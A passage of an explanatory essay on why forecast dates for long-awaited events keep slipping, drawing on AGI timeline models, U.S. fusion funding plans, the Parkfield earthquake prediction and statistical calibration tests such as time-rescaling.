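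How quickly the forecaster gives up on AI also varies. The commenter who worked out the normal version explained its steep fall by saying that most of the desk's drawers are near 2050, so the searcher has opened nearly all of them by 2070. With a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance that AI ever arrives would be down to 17% in 2070. The only features common to all three versions are that this chance falls and that it reaches 82% at the median date for AI that does arrive, which is 2050 for the first two and about 2035 for the exponential.

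Another commenter had suggested that an exponential was a more natural model of waiting. The reply was to treat AI as a series of breakthroughs, each with an exponential wait. With five breakthroughs averaging ten years each, the chance of AI ever arriving, if it hasn't already, is 80% in 2050, much like the other versions, but falls to 47% in 2080 and below 1% by 2150. With a single exponential wait, it is still about 30% in 2150. The total of several independent waits is more predictable than a single wait, so a long delay counts more heavily against the model. This conclusion assumes that the steps are independent and that their average length is known. After fifty years of overruns, a sensible forecaster would have reason to doubt the ten-year average before concluding that AI was impossible.

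### Soon, or else much later

Some forecasters expect AGI either within a few years or after a much longer delay. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, argues that computing power and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so by then either AI will be good enough to sustain its own progress or progress will slow. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028 to 2032, the chance of it arriving in any given year should drop substantially. The author very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one that ends before 2036 and 30% to everything else, and warns that these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. If the fast scenario fails, the other two become equally likely.

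The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) summed up a similar view as "this decade or bust", then explained that he meant a lower probability per year after 2030. "Bust" here means a long delay, not never. He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", but the lognormal hazard rates in the previous section fell gently after their peak. The sharp drop he expects comes from his separate argument that growth in computing power has to stop.

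To see how such a forecast should change over time, suppose an event is certain to happen, with a 2/3 chance of coming around year 5 and a 1/3 chance of coming around year 50. The timing in each case follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 year for the early case and 10 years for the late one. The mean wait is again 20 years.

| Years without the event | Chance it is the late case | Mean forecast date | Median forecast date | Mean date if exponential |
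|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20.0 | 5.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 33% | 20.0 | 5.7 | 22 |
| 4 | 37% | 22.0 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 6 | 76% | 39.5 | 45.9 | 26 |
| 8 | over 99% | 49.9 | 50.0 | 28 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40 |

The mean date hardly moves for four years, jumps 28 years later over the next four, and then stays the same. The exponential date moves one year later every year. The jump balances the chance of early success, because a 2/3 chance of the event arriving 15 years before the mean date offsets a 1/3 chance of a 30-year postponement.

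The median moves even more abruptly. Once it falls between the two peaks, the hazard rate at that date is close to zero, so the median crosses the gap within months.

It is debatable how sharp the jump should be. In another online exchange, a researcher had given transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. A critic pointed out that this meant the probability added each year fell from 3.75 percentage points before 2040 to 1 point after. The researcher replied that the boom in spending on computing power couldn't last. The critic agreed, but thought so sudden a drop would require being very sure that the boom would end right around 2040. The critic seems right, because uncertainty about when the boom ends widens the first peak, which spreads the postponement over more years without making it smaller.

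The late case may have no peak. If it depends on a scientific breakthrough that could come at any time, its hazard rate is constant, and the forecast date will jump once and then slip by one year every year. A forecaster who really holds a two-peaked view can announce the jump in advance, for example by saying in year 0 that the forecast will be year 50 if nothing has happened by year 8. Announcing the jump in advance makes it easier to distinguish from an excuse.

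### "Still twenty years, if it works at all"

Suppose an expert on a new kind of reactor thinks there is a 20% chance that it can never work. If it can work, it has a known, constant 5% chance of succeeding each year. The mean remaining wait, if the reactor can work, then stays at 20 years until it succeeds.

| Years without success | Mean wait if it works | Chance it ever works | Chance of success in the next 20 years | Median wait, counting "never" |
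|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 80% | 51% | 20 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 60% | 38% | 37 years |
| 40 | 20 years | 35% | 22% | none |
| 60 | 20 years | 17% | 10% | none |

An interviewer who returned every 20 years would hear "still twenty years, if it works at all" each time, and might report only the first half. Yet over the first 40 years the expert's estimated chance of success within two decades has fallen by more than half, entirely because the expert has grown more doubtful that it will ever work. If the expert had given a plain median instead, the same beliefs would have produced "20 years", then "37 years", and after year 28 no date, because "never" would have become the more likely outcome.

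The phrase doesn't prove that the expert is updating. An expert who still put the chance of eventual success at 80% after 20 years without the event, and with no good news to offset them, would be making the same mistake as the students who kept the desk at 80%. The interviewer has to ask for that probability each time to find out. Even then, a confident expert can look stubborn for a long time, because someone who starts at 95% should still be at 87% after 20 years and 72% after 40. If the expert is also unsure of the 5% rate, the mean wait should lengthen too, so an unchanged "twenty years" would need another justification.

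## Counting progress and effort instead of years

The reactor expert who says "still twenty years, if it works at all" learns from each passing year only that the reactor hasn't worked yet. Most real experts can also see which parts of the problem their colleagues have solved, how much money has come in and how many people are working on it. This information can move a forecast date much faster than the passage of time alone. Experts whose dates keep slipping also have a defence if they forecast how much work was needed and nobody paid for that work.

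### Four steps, and then a fifth

Suppose a team must finish a project's four steps in order. Each step has a constant hazard rate of 20% a year once the team starts on it, so each takes 5 years on average and the whole project takes 20. While the team is working on a step, the expected remaining time stays the same, as it does for the atom, so the forecast date moves one year later every year. When the team finishes a step, the forecast date moves 5 years earlier.

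| Year | What happens | Forecast date just before | Forecast date just after | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Work begins | – | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | The team finishes step 1 | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| 12 | The team finishes step 2 | 27 | 22 | 10 |
| 15 | The team discovers a fifth step | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | The team finishes step 3 | 35 | 30 | 10 |

The drops and the drift balance, since a 20% chance per year of a 5-year drop offsets a slip of one year per year.

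In year 20, this team expects to need another 10 years. An outsider who knew about the original four steps but not which ones were finished would say 9 years, averaging over the possibilities that one, two, three or all four steps remain. The team's own forecast would be 5 years if it had finished three steps and 20 if it had finished none.

A team that says "twenty years" at the start and again in year 20 has either finished no steps, which had only a 2% chance if the original estimates were right, or found a new step for every one it finished. An outsider can ask the team which of these happened, but there is no such question to ask about the atom.

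The fifth step was bad luck only if the team had good reason to think its list was complete. A planner who adds up the known steps and forecasts 20 years is assuming that there are no others. If every finished step instead has a one in five chance of revealing another, each counts as 1/(1 − 1/5) = 1.25 steps, and the correct forecast at the start is 25 years.

Counting finished steps can also mislead when the team works on all of them at once. If a project needs four parallel steps with equal constant hazard rates and takes 20 years on average, each step takes 9.6 years on average. The expected remaining time falls from 20 years to 17.6 when the team finishes the first step, to 14.4 after the second and to 9.6 after the third. Nearly half of the original expected wait remains when three quarters of the steps are done, because the project must still wait for the slowest step.

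### When each idea speeds up the next

In the example above, finishing a step doesn't make the next one quicker. Some people expect AI research to be different, because better AI could do more of the research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) works out what forecasts would look like in that case.

Their model describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI capability grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960, three researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In the AI model, separate ideas arrive at random, and each multiplies capability by some factor. The rate at which new ideas arrive rises as a power of capability. The explosion is the moment by which infinitely many ideas have arrived, so it marks the point where the model breaks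 down.

Suppose that each idea doubles capability and that the power, which the paper calls the growth exponent, is 0.39. Each idea then multiplies the arrival rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. If the first idea takes 4.5 months on average, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6 and so on. The average waits for an infinite series of ideas add up to only 19 months.

The forecast date moves much as it did for the four-step project. Until the first idea arrives, the expected remaining time stays at 19 months, so the date moves one month later each month. When the first idea arrives, the expected remaining time falls to 14.5 months, and the date moves 4.5 months earlier. The second idea moves it 3.4 months earlier. A chart of the forecast date shows steady rises interrupted by sudden drops, each smaller than the last.

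As the explosion approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms, but the uncertainty relative to the remaining time stays the same, because the model repeats itself on a smaller scale after every idea. With doubling-sized ideas, the standard deviation is always 37% of the mean, which is 7 months when 19 remain and about 19 days when 1.7 months remain. In the four-step project, the relative uncertainty grows, from 50% with four steps left to 100% with one. The constant 37% holds only if the forecaster knows the growth exponent and the other parameters. A forecaster still learning them would also become more certain as they learned.

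The size of the ideas matters a great deal. In the next table, the initial pace of progress is constant and only its lumpiness varies. Li and colleagues also imagine an observer who knows the starting rate and how much each idea would speed up progress in an explosion, but not whether an explosion is under way. The last two columns give the number of ideas this observer needs to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate, and the average time left at that point.

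| Effect of one idea on capability | Mean time to explosion | 90% range | Ideas needed to detect it | Mean time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% gain | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold gain | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

An observer can forecast the event precisely and well in advance if progress comes in many small steps. With only a few large steps, there is little to count, and the observer learns what is happening almost too late to act on it.

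Everything so far assumes the growth exponent is known, but uncertainty about it changes the forecast far more than lumpiness does. When ideas are small, the time to the explosion is inversely proportional to the exponent. An exponent of 0.39 gives about 17 months, 0.039 about 14 years, and 0.0039 about 139 years. If the forecaster gives some probability density to values all the way down to zero, the chance of waiting longer than t falls only as 1/t, so the mean wait is infinite, even if the forecaster counts only cases where the explosion happens. An unknown constant hazard rate that might be close to zero gives an infinite mean wait for the same reason.

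To illustrate this, Li and colleagues spread the forecaster's beliefs over a published range of estimates for how strongly research feeds back on itself. This gives a 74% chance that the exponent is positive and the explosion happens. Among those cases, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% take longer than 5 years and 7% longer than 10.

Li and colleagues state that none of these numbers is an empirical forecast of AI development. Nobody has measured the size of an "idea", and whether the explosion happens depends on details of the model. If every idea takes some fixed time to deploy, however short, capability still grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite. Ideas are also hard to count. Li and colleagues mention the 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Three of them had to be withdrawn a day later because of a sign error, so even a simple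 count of results can go down.

### Clocks that run on effort

When people can't agree on the steps a project requires, a forecaster can count the effort that goes into it instead. Suppose a project needs 20 units of work and full funding pays for one unit a year. A forecaster who expects full funding says the project is 20 years away. If the sponsor provides only half the funding, the team finishes 10 units in those 20 years, and the other 10 will take 20 more years at that pace. The forecaster therefore says "twenty years" again, and both forecasts follow from the same correct estimate of the work.

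But the first forecast was based on a full budget and the second on half of one. Anyone who had expected half the funding from the start should have said "forty years" and later "twenty", and the predicted date would not have moved. A forecaster who blames a slipped date on funding therefore needs to have stated the assumed budget in advance.

The choice between counting effort and counting years also matters when the amount of work needed is unknown. If each unit of work has a 5% chance of producing the event, the expected remaining work is 20 units, however many the team has already completed. At half funding, when the team completes half a unit a year, the forecast is 40 years at the start and still 40 years two decades later if the event hasn't happened, so the forecaster can't claim that the team is halfway there.

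In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written in 2021 for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson based an AI forecast almost entirely on measures of this kind. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only annual figures for the effort put into it and the news that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then estimated how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

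Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 20% chance, but replaced its implausible 50% chance of success in the first year with a **first-trial probability** that the forecaster has to choose. If it is 1/N, then after n failed trials the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(N + n), under his preferred setting for how fast to learn from failure. Multiplying the chances of failure gives the probability of at least one success in the next k trials:

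**k / (N + n + k − 1).**

He chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a trial of one calendar year, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based this on a handful of comparisons, which he called fairly weak. One was a list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to develop and eventually did, in a median of 75 years. That list leaves out the failures, so he allowed for a lower success rate. A value of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of success in the first century. Famous mathematical conjectures, which he thought were the least relevant comparison, had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year.

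With 64 failed years by the end of 2020 and 16 years left through 2036, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 4%. The 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 couldn't be relying mainly on the fact that it hadn't been developed yet. They must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or have had other evidence.

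The forecast creeps quickly, though. The mean further wait is infinite, and the median is N + n − 1 years. The median wait grows by a year with every year that passes without the event, so the median date moves two years later each year.

Davidson then changed the clock. He compared three definitions of a trial:

| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
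| A 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

(The percentages are chances of AGI by 2036.) He used percentage increases because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort AGI would require. On this view, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

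For the researcher clock, for example, he used growth rates of 4.3% a year for a typical research field and 11% for AI research. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years count as about 159 and the 16 future years as about 40, so the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The probability less than doubles although the clock runs two and a half times as fast, because the number of past failures also rises.

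The computing clock gave about 10% by a similar method. Its estimate rose to 15% mostly because Davidson gave half the weight to the view that the count should start when researchers could first afford about as much computing power as a human brain has, which happened only recently. On that view, earlier failures are no more informative than failed attempts to fly before anyone had an engine.

He combined all three clocks with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible and arrived at a central estimate of an **8% chance of AGI by 2036**. Other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists his later probabilities as about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so his median date is after 2100.

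He also tested models with several steps. In these models, the chance of success per trial starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about 50 years, their answers were within a factor of two of the single-step model's. A forecaster who can't see how many steps are finished has to allow for the possibility that only one is left.

The 8% figure is now only of historical interest, and one of its inputs looked doubtful even in 2021. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, about 20 times what GPT-3 cost in 2020. But he also noted that spending had grown more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018, a pace that would reach $100 million in under three years.

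The more serious problem is that he deliberately left out evidence of how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. He acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence, and that he meant the 8% as a starting point to update. In 2021 he could write that the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By August 2026, according to figures that Li and colleagues cite, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't measure useful research, but someone isolated since 1956 would be unlikely to have guessed it. Forecasters who look at capabilities now give much earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median, for example, is 2030, for a milestone at least as demanding as Davidson's.

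Davidson's estimate based on calendar years has meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the formula gives a probability of 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%, that it will arrive in the following ten years. That is correct if all you know is that six more years have passed without AGI, but it is a poor estimate for anyone who has used the systems built in that time.

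### Fusion: the dates and the budgets

Fusion has the clearest record of forecasts that depended on effort, because the planners wrote down their conditions. The familiar joke that fusion is always thirty years away leaves out those conditions.

In the 1950s, American, British and Soviet scientists worked in secret on using magnetic fields to hold a gas hot enough for fusion. Dean (2004) recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the gas, called a plasma, proved much harder to contain than they had hoped. Their governments declassified the research in 1958. A decade later, Soviet scientists reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, and other countries rushed to build their own.

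After this success and the oil shock of 1973, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration drew up its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan contained five schedules, or "Logics", for reaching a demonstration reactor, which would produce electricity and lead directly to commercial plants.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | An arbitrary level, to build basic understanding | Might never come |
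| II. Moderately expanding | Growing, but new projects wait for money | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive | Ample, within reasonable limits | Late 1990s (reference date 1998) |
| IV. Accelerated | Money is a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s |
| V. Maximum effective effort | All reasonable requests met at once | Around 1990 |

The same experts estimated that fusion could arrive in 14 years, in 22 years or possibly never, depending on the budget. They estimated a total cost of about $15 billion, in 1978 dollars, from 1978 until the first demonstration reactor began operating. The 1998 date was tied to a particular budget, so anyone who quotes it as a failed forecast should also state that budget.

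Congress adopted the goal in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980. The Act called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, with a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Within months, the new Reagan administration declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the Act. The United States built none of the major test machines that were supposed to follow the large tokamak then under construction at Princeton.

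Around 1990, a government advisory committee proposed 2025 as the new date for a demonstration plant. It wanted the annual budget to rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress instead cut it to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. It also ordered the closure of the Princeton machine and American withdrawal from ITER, the planned international reactor. The programme became a science programme with no target date, close to what the 1976 planners had called Logic I.

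The plan to spend $15 billion over the 20 years to 1998 would have required an average of $750 million a year in 1978 dollars. Consumer prices rose about two and a half times between 1978 and 1997, so the 1997 budget was worth about $90 million in 1978 dollars. At that rate, spending $15 billion would take roughly 160 years.

The official dates creep as Turchi remembers. In 1976 the reference date was 22 years away, and in 1990 the new one was 35 years away. The date had moved 27 years in 14, a slip rate of nearly two. But over that time the planners had lost most of the money the first date depended on, and under their own plan that alone should have delayed the date by decades.

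This is a good defence of the 1976 plan, especially since the planners stated the condition beforehand. The reason for the first cuts also supports it. Governments lost interest in fusion because energy became cheaper, not because the experiments were failing. Dean reports that confinement improved by a factor of millions over two decades, and that the three largest tokamaks, in the United States, Britain and Japan, reached conditions close to those at which fusion releases as much energy as heating the plasma consumes. He chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he had a stake in this account, but the budget figures don't depend on his judgement.

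A lack of money doesn't explain why the hopes of the 1950s failed, because the physics was harder than expected. Nor is it clear that full funding would have been enough later. The Energy Research and Development Administration listed physics and engineering results alongside funding among the factors that would set the pace, and the aggressive schedule assumed adequate progress. Congress's auditors concluded in GAO's *Fusion* (1979) that "formidable physics and engineering problems" remained, and that nobody could judge fusion's commercial potential until researchers had solved them. GAO also advised against a separate civilian programme for laser-driven fusion until experiments had shown that the method could work.

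Some of the later cuts had technical causes too. By the early 1990s, many scientists thought the tokamak was too complicated and probably too expensive for a power plant, and their opposition further slowed the American tokamak effort. Funding and progress are hard to separate when sponsors respond to disappointing results by cutting funding.

The closest thing to a test of whether full funding would have kept the 1976 schedule is a fusion project that did get its money. The American military paid for the National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser built to make a fuel pellet ignite. In 2004 its target date was around 2010, but it first produced more fusion energy than the laser delivered in December 2022. That delay of about twelve years, with the machine built and running, suggests that the 1976 schedule would probably have slipped even with full funding, though nobody knows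 by how much. Dean thinks that one cancelled tokamak would by itself have achieved ignition by 2004, but nobody can check this.

The planners were also at fault for presenting their dates without the probability of each budget, which a reader needed to estimate when fusion would arrive. The 1998 date described what the country could do if it chose to. Someone who in 1976 gave even odds to Logic I, and took seriously the warning that it might never produce a reactor, had no mean date to offer and barely a median. By 1990 the planners had seen one funded schedule collapse, and they published another that required the budget to double.

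Recent fusion dates refer to different events. In 2025, ITER, which will never generate electricity, planned to begin experiments with full fusion fuel in 2039, and the British government wanted a prototype power plant by 2040. The American company Helion was planning to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and its rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to run a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Neither company had yet built a machine that produced more energy than it used, so their dates depend on unfinished technical steps as well as on investors. If a company doesn't say now how much money its date requires, it won't be able to defend a missed date later as the 1976 planners could.

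## Too optimistic, or a harder problem than expected?

When a forecast date passes, outsiders often can't check the budgets or count the finished steps. They may know only that experts once called an event 20 years away and that it still hasn't happened 60 years later. To decide whether the experts were too optimistic, unlucky or slow to learn, we first need to know how unlikely such a long wait was under their own forecast.

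### Sixty years without the event

Suppose a critic says the experts should have expected a mean wait of 60 years, with a constant hazard rate. If the critic is right, the chance of waiting more than 60 years is e^(−1), or 36.8%. Dividing this by the chance of the same wait under the experts' forecast gives the likelihood ratio. An observer who sees such a wait should multiply the odds that the critic is right by this ratio. The table shows the ratio for five forecasts from earlier sections, all with a mean of 20 years.

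| Experts' forecast | Chance of waiting over 60 years | Likelihood ratio for the critic | Mean years left at year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | practically zero | hundreds of trillions | 0.6 |
| Exponential | 5.0% | 7.4 | 20 |
| Lognormal | 5.5% | 6.7 | 40 |
| Easy or hard problem | 6.3% | 5.8 | 97 |
| Gamma prior | 6.4% | 5.7 | 50 |

The wait refutes the normal forecast. The experts who made it were far too sure of their schedule, whatever average wait they expected. The evidence against the other four forecasts is moderate. An observer who started with even odds between the experts and the critic should now give the critic an 85% to 88% chance of being right. One who started by giving the critic a 10% chance should now give 39% to 45%.

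A thick-tailed forecast does little to excuse the experts, even though it allows for very long waits. The mean is fixed at 20 years, so a forecaster who gives more probability to waits of several centuries has to move most of the other possible arrivals earlier. A Pareto distribution with a mean wait of 20 years and an exponent of 1.1 has a much thicker tail than anything in the table, yet it gives only a 2.3% chance of waiting more than 60 years.

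Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, limits this defence. If the mean wait is 20 years, the chance of waiting at least 60 years can't exceed one third, whatever the distribution. To reach that limit, a forecaster would have to give the event a two-thirds chance of happening immediately and a one-third chance of happening in exactly 60 years.

The tail makes much more difference to the next forecast. The last four forecasters in the table have almost equally embarrassing records, but their correct forecasts in year 60 range from 20 to 97 years.

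The case against the experts is weaker if they meant "twenty years" as a median, because a constant hazard rate then leaves a one in eight chance of waiting at least 60 years. It would also weaken if the event happened in year 60. The critic's likelihood ratio against the exponential forecast would then drop from 7.4 to 2.5, because the event was three times as likely at that moment under the experts' hazard rate as under the critic's.

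### The Parkfield earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985, scientists at the US Geological Survey published a thin-tailed forecast that the next one would come around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come by the end of 1992. It came on 28 September 2004, more than ten years after that window ended (*New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, 2024).

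If we treat the prediction as a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2.5 years, the chance of no earthquake until September 2004 was about 1 in 100 billion. A memoryless forecast, in which the chance of an earthquake doesn't depend on the time since the last one, would have given about a 40% chance of no earthquake between 1985 and that date with a mean of 22 years, so the earthquake was late only relative to a very precise schedule.

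The scientists got that precision by leaving out the 1934 earthquake, which didn't fit their model of a fault that breaks at regular intervals. After the window closed, a working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council concluded in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993) that the forecasters should have included the probability that their model was wrong, which would have widened the window.

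Even a little doubt about their model would have greatly changed the scientists' forecast. Suppose they had given their model a 90% probability and the memoryless alternative 10%. The chance of no earthquake by the end of 1992 was 5% under their model and about 70% under the alternative. When none had occurred by then, Bayes' rule would have raised the probability of the alternative to about 60%.

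Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, also objected that the prediction ignored simpler explanations, such as one that kept the 1934 earthquake. He argued that these would remain the better explanations even if an earthquake came soon. He also found that the forecasters had failed to update on the day they made the prediction. They already knew in 1985 that the earthquake hadn't happened yet, and correcting for this would have ended the 95% window in October 1991.

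By 1993, according to NEPEC, the seismologists' estimates took the missing earthquake into account and clustered around 10% a year. At that rate, Parkfield had about a 30% chance of staying quiet until September 2004, so the later estimates fit the outcome well. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) warn that later versions of the regular-earthquake model, revised after earlier ones failed, are harder to refute because they have more adjustable parameters.

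### When is it right to repeat "twenty years"?

Whether an expert can still justifiably say "twenty years" in year 60 depends on what the expert believed at the start. That answer is correct if the hazard rate was known and constant. If the rate was constant but unknown, the expert has revised the estimate too little. If the expert started with the normal distribution, the original schedule failed decades ago, so saying "twenty years" again sets a new schedule that needs a new justification.

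An expert who doesn't know the hazard rate could reply that good news kept offsetting the effect of the wait. Under the gamma prior, which is equivalent to three successes in 40 years of comparable attempts, the mean remaining time after t years without the event and s further successes in such attempts is (40 + t)/(2 + s). This stays at 20 years only if s is 1 in year 20, 2 in year 40 and 3 in year 60. The expert is therefore claiming news worth about one extra success every 20 years, and should be able to say what it was.

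An expert who says the field has sped up can give its current pace. In their model of an intelligence explosion, Li and colleagues tie plans to the current expected doubling time of AI capability instead of a calendar date. An outsider can check a claimed doubling time long before the event is due.

### Adding up the stated hazard

Careful experts change their forecasts as they learn, so judging them only by their first forecast would be unfair. A fairer test uses the probabilities they state along the way. Each year, the forecaster writes down the current hazard rate, and an observer adds up these rates until the event happens. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the total follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

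This is easy to show for a forecast that never changes. The cumulative hazard at arrival exceeds x only if the event hasn't happened by the time the total reaches x, which has probability e^(−x).

We can see why it also holds for forecasts that change by using a clock that advances by the stated hazard instead of by the calendar. In a short interval dt, the clock advances by h dt, which for a calibrated forecaster is also the probability that the event happens in that interval. The event therefore always has a hazard rate of 1 on this clock. If bad news leads a forecaster to halve the stated hazard rate, the clock runs half as fast, but the event still has the same chance of happening per unit of clock time.

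Statisticians call this the time-rescaling theorem. *On Firing Rate Estimation for Dependent Interspike Intervals* (2013) states it for nerve cells, whose chance of firing depends on when they last fired. Neuroscientists use the theorem to check models of how these cells fire.

| Total stated hazard without the event | Chance of getting this far, if calibrated |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
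| 1 | 37% |
| 2.3 | 10% |
| 3 | 5% |

Adding 5% a year for sixty years gives a total of 3. A forecaster with the gamma prior, who lowers the hazard rate from 7.5% to 3% over the same period, reaches 2.7. The fusion dates that Turchi remembers imply a total of 2.2 between year 10 and year 30, if the only new information was that fusion had not yet arrived. A calibrated forecaster would exceed that total about one time in nine, so the dates look less bad under this test than they do in the joke.

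The test also works in the other direction. If the event happens when the total is only 0.05, the forecaster was probably too pessimistic.

Yearly probabilities need to be converted before they are added. A probability p for the coming year corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p). *Rescaling, thinning or complementing?* (2010) calls adding the raw probabilities naïve time-rescaling. The difference is negligible for a probability of 5%, which gives a hazard of 0.051, but not for 50%, which gives 0.69.

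Rounding can do more damage. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change. The forecasters had to answer in 10-point steps, and 65% of their answers were zero. Taken literally, a zero means the event can't happen, so a single occurrence refutes it, even if the forecaster meant "about 3%".

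The same forecasters gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years, which show how they expected the hazard rate to change. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years and assumes a constant, known hazard rate should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than a constant rate implies. Tetlock and colleagues think these forecasters may have stuck too closely to their first number. But someone who doesn't know the hazard rate should also expect it to fall as time passes, so some of these low answers may have been correct.

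A forecaster can avoid failing the hazard test by always saying "twenty years, give or take two". The chance of the event in the next year is then almost zero, so the total of these yearly chances barely grows. The problem shows up in the slip rate, because the date in such a forecast should, on average, hardly move. If it has slipped by 60 years in 60 years, the forecaster has either received the same unexpected bad news year after year or failed to account for the time that has passed.

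The forecaster also has to state the hazard rates in advance. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) warns that testing a model on the same events used to fit it tends to overstate the p-value, so the model looks better than it is. A historian who infers an expert's hazard rates after learning when the event happened may make the same mistake.

### Ten technologies at once

A total of 1 or 2 for a single event is unremarkable, so the test is useful only with more events. Suppose experts call each of ten technologies 20 years away, with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. Four arrive, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. The other six still have not arrived after 30 years.

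The four technologies that arrived took 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, for a total of 50. The other six went 30 years each without arriving, which adds 180 and brings the total to 230 technology-years of waiting. At a 5% chance per year, we would expect 11.5 arrivals in that much waiting, but there were four.

The expected number of arrivals, 11.5, is higher than the number of technologies because it is based on total technology-years, and each technology adds to that total until it arrives. If the experts had been right, most of the ten technologies would have arrived early and stopped adding to it. On average, 7.8 would have arrived by year 30, which is 5% of the roughly 155 technology-years that would have accumulated. The chance of four or fewer arrivals would have been about 1%.

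*Semiparametric Regression for Discrete Time-to-Event Data* (2017) describes the same calculation for individual cases. Each case's score, called a martingale residual, is the observed number of events minus the number expected up to the last observation. The technology that arrived in year 5 scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each one that has not arrived scores 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The ten scores add up to −7.5, which is the 4 observed arrivals minus the 11.5 expected.

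The calculation has to include the technologies that haven't arrived. The four that did took 12.5 years on average, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that the experts had been too pessimistic. With all ten included, the best estimate of the mean wait is 230/4, or about 58 years. The likelihood ratio in favor of the critic who said 60 years is now 26, compared with 7.4 after 60 years of waiting for a single event. The estimate is still rough, with a 95% range of about 22 to 210 years.

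Uncertainty about the hazard rates doesn't clear the experts of being too optimistic if the technologies are unrelated. If each technology has its own unknown rate, with the gamma prior, the chance that six or more of the ten are still missing after 30 years is only 0.4%. If the same unknown rate applies to all ten, perhaps because they all need the same new material, the chance rises to 7%, so the delays are much weaker evidence that the experts were too optimistic.

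Ten events can test the average forecast but reveal little about the shape of the distribution. If a forecaster is calibrated, 1 − e^(−H) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, where H is the forecaster's stated hazard added up over the wait until the event arrives. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (2026) checks models of event times by measuring the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions of this quantity. One model had a gap of 0.395 on a set of hospital records, which is very poor for a test with thousands of events. With ten events, a gap of that size wouldn't be significant at the 5% level.

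### A hundred earthquake zones

Seismologists have run a test of this kind. For each of about 100 zones around the Pacific, Nishenko estimated the probability of a "characteristic" large earthquake within 5, 10 and 20 years of the start of 1989. In *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1995) checked the forecasts for the first five years. The forecasts implied 9.2 earthquakes, but only two of the required size occurred. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

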